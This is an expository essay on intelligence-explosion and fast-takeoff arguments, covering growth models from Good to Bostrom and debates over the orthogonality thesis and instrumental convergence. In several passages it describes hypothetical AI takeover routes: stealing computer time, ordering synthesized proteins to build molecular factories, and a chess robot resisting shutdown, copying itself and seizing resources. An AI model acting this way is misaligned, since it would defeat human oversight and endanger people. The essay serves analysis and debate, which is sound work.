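# Fast-takeoff intelligence explosion scenarios: their assumptions, and the critics who tie intelligence to human values

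## The argument and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each step helping the next, so that capability rises at an accelerating rate. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Later writers added the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. They warned that within days, months or a few years of building an AI as capable as themselves, people might face one far more capable, with goals that left no room for humans. Some critics doubt that the growth would sustain itself. Others doubt that anything could be so intelligent and still have goals foreign to human life, because they think intelligence and human values are inseparable.

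The growth half of the argument has recently moved from speculation towards policy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary but still want governments to prepare. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

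### Intelligence, goals and superintelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed the definitions of intelligence that psychologists had proposed and condensed them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts. In their formal model, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player learns this from the results and changes the guess.

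Under this definition, an agent's intelligence does not depend on whether its goal is worthwhile. Whoever sets up the environment decides what earns reward, and an agent that excels at collecting it counts as intelligent whether the reward is for curing a disease or stacking bricks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave much the same definition in 2019, writing that an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Müller and Cannon (2021), who quote Russell in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve given goals without assessing the goals themselves. They contrast it with general intelligence, which is human-like, works across domains and, on their account, includes reflecting on one's goals. Much of the later disagreement depends on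 which of these a writer has in mind.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it serves another goal. If a woman saves up for a flight to see her grandson, the visit is her final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. To say that a machine "wants" an outcome means that it picks its actions by how well they bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

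The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the argument its best-known form, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and leaves open whether it would be conscious. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also points out that the argument can be made even if "intelligence" does not name one measurable quantity, provided that some particular skill, such as programming, helps to produce systems with more of that skill, and that the abilities people care about rise along with it.

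### The loop and its speed

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does more of the improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a chain in which one system builds a second, which builds a third, and so on. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

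A research operation made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can also go through this loop, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, although the phrase suggests a lone program rewriting its own code. The process is recursive because the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, so heavier use of AI in a laboratory does not by itself show that the loop is running. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes better performance on a task from a better capacity to improve. For example, an AI that gets better at finding cheaper ways to train AI has become better at improving, unlike one that only gets better at translating Portuguese.

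The word "singularity" is common in this literature but best avoided, because its meaning varies. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* uses it only for the end state of an intelligence explosion, Chalmers uses it for the explosion itself, and Ord uses it for a point at which a curve in a mathematical model goes to infinity.

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Many writers now use "fast" for a takeoff lasting months too, reasonably, since few legislatures or regulators could do much in that time either. A forecast of "fast takeoff" therefore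 means little unless the forecaster specifies how long it would last.

### The argument in six premises

Müller and Cannon reduce the case for danger to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had promoted the argument for years, cut it finer. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) treats the intelligence explosion as just one of five factual theses, each open to dispute on its own. Six premises are enough to show where the objections land:

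1. AI can do the work of improving AI.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker.
3. Diminishing returns and bottlenecks do not stop this before AI far exceeds humans.
4. The gain comes too fast for people to find and correct mistakes.
5. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
6. Most final goals give an agent reasons to seek power and to resist change.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to support the conclusion that there will be an intelligence explosion ending in superintelligence. The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. Chalmers describes one way the thesis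 might fail, in which a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next round, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. AI would still be improving AI, but the total gain would level off at about 21 per cent and there would be no explosion.

Shrinking gains of this kind are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues list. Research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow it. Some tasks may prove hard to automate, and those would limit the pace of everything else. Some steps also take a long time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more no matter who runs it. The argument requires a ceiling far above the human level and a feedback loop that continues until AI is well beyond us. Premise 3 does not require growth to continue forever. Ord, who studies models in which capability becomes infinite on a definite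 date, doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen.

Premise 4, which turns the explosion into a fast takeoff, depends on how long each cycle takes and how quickly people can respond. The 49 generations take about four years at a month each, or seven weeks at a day each. Ord worries that bigger jumps between releases would leave no moderately powerful systems whose ill effects people could learn from. Chan and colleagues add that people who hand over the research lose practice at spotting its flaws, and that some defences are slower than the threats they counter. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another.

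None of this yet makes the outcome bad. A fast takeoff could bring medical cures decades early. Premises 5 and 6 supply the danger.

Premise 5 is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have "more or less any final goal". The "more or less" allows for a few odd cases. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis has two readings, one stronger than the other. On the possibility reading, such combinations can exist. The LessWrong entry *orthogonality thesis* presents it this way, as a claim that the space of possible designs contains both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. On the stronger, practical reading, the methods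 developers actually use could readily produce an AI with inhuman goals. A warning about real AI systems needs the practical reading, or something close to it, because a genius obsessed with paperclips could be possible even if no one's training methods would produce one.

Premise 6 is known as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental ones. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal, and has more computers. Bostrom says the claim holds for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all. An agent may have no reason to seize resources, for example, if it faces strong rivals or would have to give up too much to get them. Greater intelligence is also useful for many different goals, so an agent with almost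 any ambitious goal would have some reason to help improve AI, which links this premise to the first three.

If "can" in premise 5 has its practical sense, premises 5 and 6 imply that a superintelligence might well compete with people for what they need and resist their attempts to alter it. Premise 4 implies that people would not get a second chance.

Either claim, fast takeoff or orthogonality, could be true without the other. Chalmers describes a world with a fast takeoff in which orthogonality is false. If Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is fully moral, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. Chalmers leans instead towards David Hume's view that reason does not settle what one values. Orthogonality could also be true while AI crept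 past human ability over fifty years, in which case strange goals would have time to show up in weak systems, where people could still fix them. Evidence about bottlenecks therefore has little bearing on what goals an AI would have, and most arguments about goals don't affect estimates of takeoff speed.

### Four claims about intelligence and values

Writers who object to premise 5 make at least four different claims, and they often run them together.

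One claim is that intelligence requires some values. A satnav with no destination has no basis for choosing one road over another, however good its map. Legg and Hutter accept this claim, writing that without an objective, an agent's intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, so that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that scenarios built on an absolute separation of the two are highly unrealistic. That may be a fair description of organisms, but an agent that needs some goal does not need any particular one, just as a satnav works equally well whether its user's purpose is good or bad.

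A much stronger claim is that intelligence requires human values, meaning the goals, norms and concerns that people acquire from their bodies, upbringing and culture. When parents ask a babysitter to keep the children quiet until eight, any competent babysitter knows without being told not to tape the children's mouths shut. On this view, that competence comes from sharing the parents' concerns, which no list of rules could replace. Legg and Hutter quote a definition that leans in this direction from the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who describes intelligence as the set of abilities a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture. They answer that culture is part of the agent's environment, and so is one more thing for it to learn about. The main question is whether an outsider could learn human concerns well enough without having them, as a con artist learns what a victim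 loves. If that is impossible, the objection undermines premise 3 as well as premise 5, because a machine without human values would stall before it surpassed people in virtually all domains, even if it excelled at AI research.

Some critics hold that intelligence leads to correct moral values. Müller and Cannon make a weaker claim. They argue that people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, as when a boy raised in a village where everyone kicks dogs thinks about it as he gets older and stops, so one would expect a general superintelligence to be able to do the same. A machine with this ability would be moral only if clear thinking led it to the moral truth and knowing that truth changed what it did. An embezzler who knows that theft is wrong meets the first condition but not the second. Correct values might also be ones that humans dislike, and Müller and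 Cannon mention in passing the possibility that the most ethical course would be to end the human species.

The last claim is about how people build AI, not about a law of intelligence. It holds that an AI built from human data will acquire human values, much as a child picks up a local accent. Different data could have given it different values without making it less intelligent. Bostrom and Chalmers each made an early version of this claim about brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Chalmers expected an emulation to have the same basic values as its human source. Bostrom thought it might inherit its source's motives, but warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The claim now also applies to large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing. It is compatible with the possibility reading of premise 5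 and denies only the practical one. Unlike the other three claims, it can be tested fairly directly by experiments on existing systems.

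## 1965 to 2014: how self-improvement was expected to run away

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

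Writers who quote the passage often omit that condition, as the journalist James Barrat points out in a book extract published on Gizmodo. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), stops the quotation just before it. Good had been worrying about the machine's goals for some years. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and thought it could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He told his audience that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

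The condition is odd because a machine that honestly explains how to control it is already cooperating. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, objected to the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993, arguing that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that someone would probably build one within the twentieth century.

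Good's argument is strongest for the first step. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it would be a better designer than they are, so it would have a good chance of finding a better design if one exists. The same applies to its successor. But Good gave no reason to think the steps would be large or quick, and his argument is equally consistent with a long series of ever smaller improvements.

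### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff tried to put dates on runaway self-improvement. He had spent most of his career on getting machines to infer general rules from data. His central idea was that AI systems doing computer research would themselves run on the cheaper or faster computers that resulted.

Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and the researchers who make them faster are programs running on them. After the first doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed passes every finite level within four years. The tenth doubling, which brings the total gain to about a thousandfold, would take 34 hours.

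Solomonoff's own model starts more slowly and includes a budget. In 1985 the price of computing was halving about every four years. He called the size of the computer-science community *c* and set it at 1 to begin with. The computing power that a dollar buys, *x*, also starts at 1. Once machines can do research as well as people, money buys researchers, and *R* is the rate of spending on them:

dc/dt = Rx

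d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A = ln 2 / 4 ≈ 0.173 per year

In the first equation, the community grows by as many machine researchers as the money will buy at current prices. In the second, prices fall faster the more researchers there are, so a community twice the size would halve prices in two years instead of four. Combining the two gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the *c*² term, the community becomes infinitely large on a definite date.

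The time until Solomonoff's infinity depends on the budget. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and infinity arrives after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving his equation gives slightly shorter times, about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices account for most of the growth in capacity in the later stages.

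Solomonoff did not believe the infinity in his equations, writing that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and expected prices to fall enough that ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million forty years later. He thought that spending $10 million a year after that would very likely lead to a hundredfold growth in the scientific community within another 11 years. To convey the shock, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear fission, lasers and the rest of a century's discoveries arriving in a single year.

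The doubtful assumption is that *A* stays constant, so that each researcher speeds up the fall in prices as much at the end as at the beginning. Ord notes that keeping computers doubling steadily has taken more and more labour and capital, and there are limits to how fast anyone can produce a new generation of chips. Solomonoff, however, added that the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can, so a machine with *n* times the capacity might do much more than *n* times the research.

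Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how far such assumptions could be weakened before the infinity disappeared. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He soon decided that this was "surely too optimistic", because many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, and computers produce the knowledge, the result is only exponential growth. But the infinity returns if computing power grows as the square of knowledge, which could happen if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge.

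The same threshold appears in the series version. If the second generation of computers is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the generations take 2 years, then 1, then two-thirds, then a half. That total grows without limit, so an infinite number of generations can't occur in a finite time. If the second, third and fourth generations are instead 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, and so on, the infinite series takes about 3.3 years. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time, and argues that recent models have largely neglected it.

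In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) restated the problem with a single quantity *x* that grows at a rate equal to *x* raised to some power, the growth exponent. When the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential and *x* stays finite at all times. When it is 2, *x* becomes infinite at time 1, on a scale where the initial growth rate is 1. With an exponent of 1.1 this happens at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100. Any exponent above 1 makes *x* infinite at some finite time, which gets later as the exponent approaches 1.

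Moravec also found an intermediate case. If *x* grows at the rate x(1 + log x), the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate rises exponentially but *x* never becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity", preferred this kind of formula. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data, and could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

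Moravec's double exponential was hardly a more cautious forecast than his curve for an exponent of 1.1, which becomes infinite at time 10. At time 9 that curve has reached ten billion, while the double exponential has reached a number with more than 3,500 digits. A model with no singularity can therefore grow faster than one with a singularity for nearly the whole period.

### Seed AI and the return on reinvestment

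Solomonoff and Moravec modeled researchers becoming faster or more numerous, but not better at thinking. Yudkowsky's scenario was about improving the thinking itself. It involves a seed AI, a system that may begin with very modest abilities but can work on its own design, including how it thinks. Its human programmers do most of the improving at first, and the AI takes over more of the work as it gets better.

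Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that whether self-improvement runs away depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI does some mental work and uses the results to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The return is how much more mental work these let it do. Yudkowsky complained that there were already equations for economic speed-ups but almost none for minds that design better minds.

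He explained the question using the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the figure was 1.0006, and neutron levels doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the figure had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, neutron levels would have doubled every tenth of a second.

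Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's chain reaction separates the size of the return on self-improvement from the time it takes to arrive. An AI that has to wait for someone to build a chip factory gets its return slowly, while one that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, gets it almost at once. Yudkowsky did not offer the comparison as evidence about AI. Nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium, which he knew well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself.

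Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If the return on work is its natural logarithm, a million units of work yield fewer than 14 units of improvement, and adding those 14 to the million changes almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins the world economy as one more source of skilled labour, and growth speeds up gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI to get a sustained return improves itself quickly, using any resources it can reach. Yudkowsky imagined it working out how proteins fold, emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and using the products to build molecular factories and much faster computers.

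### One system or many: the debate of 2008

Yudkowsky expected the explosion. He attributed roughly the middle view to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, with whom he had argued about it on a blog in late 2008. MIRI later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability.

Hanson began with a pitch to an imaginary investor. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving the tools in private until its costs are far below everyone else's, then take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that if it sounds absurd for a company, we need some special reason to think it more plausible for a small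 team of AIs.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team produced a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and his skilled team was working on exactly the right feedback loop, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

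Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, or changes the competitor's own structure. A better text editor helps a programmer a little, but it does not improve the programmer's brain. An AI that finds a better way to reason can use it straight away to look for the next one. Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs would build up an advantage more easily than human teams with tools.

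Hanson's main evidence was economic history. He wrote that sets of tools often improve one another for a while, but that the process usually slows down. He counted only three bursts of improvement that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, in which humans displaced other apes, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming. The winners' lead over everyone else was much smaller for farming and industry than for the earliest innovations in the history of life. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaks, which let competitors copy what works, and he expected leaks to matter in the future too.

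Yudkowsky's evidence was the evolution of the human brain. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each advance should have taken natural selection much longer than the one before. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*. He added that economic history understates what an AI could do, because people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge or speed up. He called his account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified" and discussed a possible bias in it, since only an intelligent species could look back at the record.

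Neither evolution nor economic history includes the recursive self-improvement under debate. Natural selection improved brains without those brains designing their successors, and the people who reinvest the world economy's gains have minds much like those of earlier generations. Evolution gives some reason to doubt that improving intelligence gets drastically harder on the way up to the human level, but it provides no data beyond that level. Economic history is better evidence about how innovations spread among competitors than about how fast a mind could improve itself.

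In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected machine intelligence to bring a bigger break with the past than farming or industry had. Yudkowsky cites an earlier forecast by Hanson that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project would leave all the others behind. That question is less clear-cut than it seemed in 2008, because a company that can run very many copies of an AI might get the thousands of small insights it needs without sharing anything with outsiders.

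### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers put the case for an explosion into a form that critics could attack one step at a time. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

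Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++. He qualified every line of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way, such as a war or a decision not to build the systems. He allowed "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so it should eventually be possible to build a computer simulation of one that behaves as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too.

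His argument for the second premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of building intelligent systems that people can improve to build more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since parents cannot choose to have a child cleverer than any human. Writing better programs or training systems for longer is probably extendible. Brain simulation is less certain, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original, although it might run faster.

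The third premise describes the explosion and relies on the proportionality thesis to fill the gap in Good's argument. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer by δ, the thesis implies that it can design a machine more intelligent than itself by δ. That machine can do the same, and enough rounds of this produce AI++.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones, as in Solomonoff's model. Either could happen without the other. Machines might keep getting faster indefinitely without having an idea their designers couldn't have had, or each generation might be more intelligent but take just as long to produce. Both together would be the most dramatic, since each more intelligent generation would also arrive sooner.

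One person who heard Chalmers present the argument objected, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that he had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The objection is fair when applied to the proportionality thesis, because claiming that equal increases in one thing lead to equal increases in another requires a scale for both. Chalmers considered the thesis the most promising place to attack the argument, and in his 2012 reply to a journal symposium on the paper, he expressed mild disappointment that no commentator had concentrated on it.

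### Bostrom's equation

The fourth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, reduces the dispute to one equation: the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. It can vary, as it does in a jigsaw, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last few pieces are easy again because there are few places left to put them.

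Optimisation power comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. Early on, nearly all of it comes from people. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to contribute more than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability adds directly to the effort going into the next gain.

He also argued that recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A project might lack only one idea and advance rapidly once someone found it. Once the software worked, its owners could buy more computers and run more copies. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old child, but vastly faster, could master the contents of the Library of Congress within weeks.

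Readers doubted this at once. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* reading group asked why a machine with those abilities would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and why its builders would have left cheap hardware unused. Large language models have borne out the point about reading. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of text long before they could do a researcher's job, so most of the easy improvement from reading was gone before it could have contributed to a takeoff. The point about hardware is weaker, because a company that has trained a capable model can still move computers from other work to running more copies of it.

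Bostrom illustrated the equation with a numerical example. Suppose that outside effort is constant at *c* and that the system doubles in ability every 18 months. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall as the system improves, in proportion to 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. Now let the system reach the crossover, where its own effort, which Bostrom sets equal to *I*, matches the effort from outside. Total effort becomes *c* + *I*, and dividing by 1/*I* gives the equation in the book:

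dI/dt = (c + I)I

It is easier to follow if *I* is measured in units of *c*, so that it starts at 1. The same equation then reads

dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = ln 2 / 18 ≈ 0.0385 per month.

Its solution is I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)), with *t* in months. Intelligence doubles when 2^(t/18) reaches 4/3, after about 7.5 months. At 18 months the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. Bostrom puts the thousandfold gain at 17.9 months, but the formula gives 17.97, about 19 hours before intelligence becomes infinite.

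Most of the explosive growth comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/*I*. The table shows what happens if recalcitrance behaves differently after the crossover and everything else stays the same, including the level of outside effort and the rate of improvement at the crossover.

| Gain since the crossover | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I (Bostrom's example) | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I |
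|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | 17.97 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |

All three columns include recursive self-improvement, and the first doubling takes around a year in each, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart in the early months. The 18-month result requires both the feedback and falling recalcitrance, because each supplies one factor of *I*, and together they produce a growth exponent that approaches 2. With falling recalcitrance alone, if people kept up their constant effort and the system contributed nothing, a thousandfold gain would take 15 years.

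Bostrom took the 1/*I* pattern from the history of computing, where hardware and software together had doubled in power about every 18 months. The inference works only if the effort behind those doublings was roughly constant. If effort had grown as fast as computing power, the same history would imply constant recalcitrance, and the time to a thousandfold gain would come from the middle column of times instead of the first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes this kind of objection to both Chalmers and Bostrom, arguing that neither gives enough support for the growth he assumes.

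Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration, and said that physical limits would end the growth before it became infinite. He classified an 18-month takeoff as moderate, not fast. A takeoff lasting minutes or days would require much quicker doublings, which he thought possible if the improvements came from software or from computers already in place. He admitted that nothing of the kind had ever happened outside myth and religion.

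The shape of the curve also affects whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest, the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. Bostrom thought that if a takeoff lasted only hours, days or weeks, one project would almost certainly finish before any other began. His 18-month example is slower. If two projects followed that curve, starting three months apart and learning nothing from each other, the second would have improved about eightfold by the time the first had improved a thousandfold. With constant recalcitrance, the second would have improved about 890-fold by then.

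## 2008 to 2014: the claim that intelligence and goals are independent

The growth models in these debates leave out the improving system's goals. Bostrom's equation applies equally to a machine that cures diseases and to one that counts grains of sand. From 2008, a few writers drew on David Hume's eighteenth-century view of reason to argue against people who assumed that a machine clever enough to outthink everyone would also be wise enough to treat them well.

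### Hume on reason and ends

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that people can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but that reason cannot produce the wants themselves. He wrote that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger without going against reason. A person with that preference would be a monster, but could still have accurate beliefs about both outcomes.

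Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Two people can read the same sunny forecast, and one goes to the beach while the other, who burns easily, stays indoors. Hume also complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The entry *orthogonality thesis* applies a weak version of this point to AI. Anyone can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors. The number of paperclips a plan would produce is also a matter of fact, so an AI could predict it correctly whatever its preferences.

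### Omohundro's chess robot

If Hume was right, an intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people could still predict a good deal about its behaviour. He made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) and presented it in Memphis in March 2008. His example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro claimed that a powerful enough chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other people's computers and steal resources, unless its makers had designed it very carefully.

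Omohundro's argument starts with the losses that inconsistent preferences cause. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, wasting time and fuel. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids all such losses only if it acts as though it had a utility function, a score for how desirable each outcome is, and chose the option with the highest expected score. Competitors exploit people's inconsistencies one at a time, but a self-improving AI could inspect its own design and remove its inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. Omohundro therefore expected AIs of every kind to end up with a clear goal that they pursued consistently.

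Bostrom later gave a reason to doubt that the pressure toward consistency is so strong. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs about probabilities are inconsistent, but an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to spend effort making its beliefs consistent. An advanced AI might therefore be less single-minded than Omohundro's robot and still be very capable.

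Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The definition allows for a well-designed robot without these drives, and leaves open how hard it would be to design one. *AI prediction case study 5* separates two claims in his paper: that a generic AI design could end up with the drives, and that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in the paper for the first claim.

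### AIXI, an agent that cannot change its goal

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) examined three reasons a superintelligence might treat people well. It might benefit from doing so, have a lasting kindly disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman thought each of these was either insufficient or unlikely to come about unless designers worked for it. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Fox explained that self-interested kindness depends on other people's ability to monitor, reward and punish, and that people may not be able to do any of those to a superintelligence.

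As their general model of intelligent behaviour, Fox and Shulman used AIXI, a formal agent devised by Marcus Hutter. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, writes it as:

π* = arg max over π of Σ E_m[r_t | π], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here π is a policy, a rule for what to do after any series of observations, and r_t is the reward at time *t*. The letter *m* stands for a weighting of every environment that a computer program could simulate, and E_m is the average reward under that weighting. AIXI follows π*, the policy with the highest expected total reward.

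The weighting comes from Solomonoff's work on inference. AIXI discards programs that conflict with what it has observed and gives more weight to short programs than to long ones. Suppose two programs still fit everything it has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12 bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the 10-bit program gets 80 per cent and the 12-bit program 20 per cent. If the 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, and the 12-bit program predicts the reverse, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 and AIXI pulls it.

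AIXI's calculation has no step that could reject a reward as not worth having. AIXI is as intelligent as an agent can be by Legg and Hutter's definition, so it is a counterexample to any claim that intelligence in their sense requires good goals.

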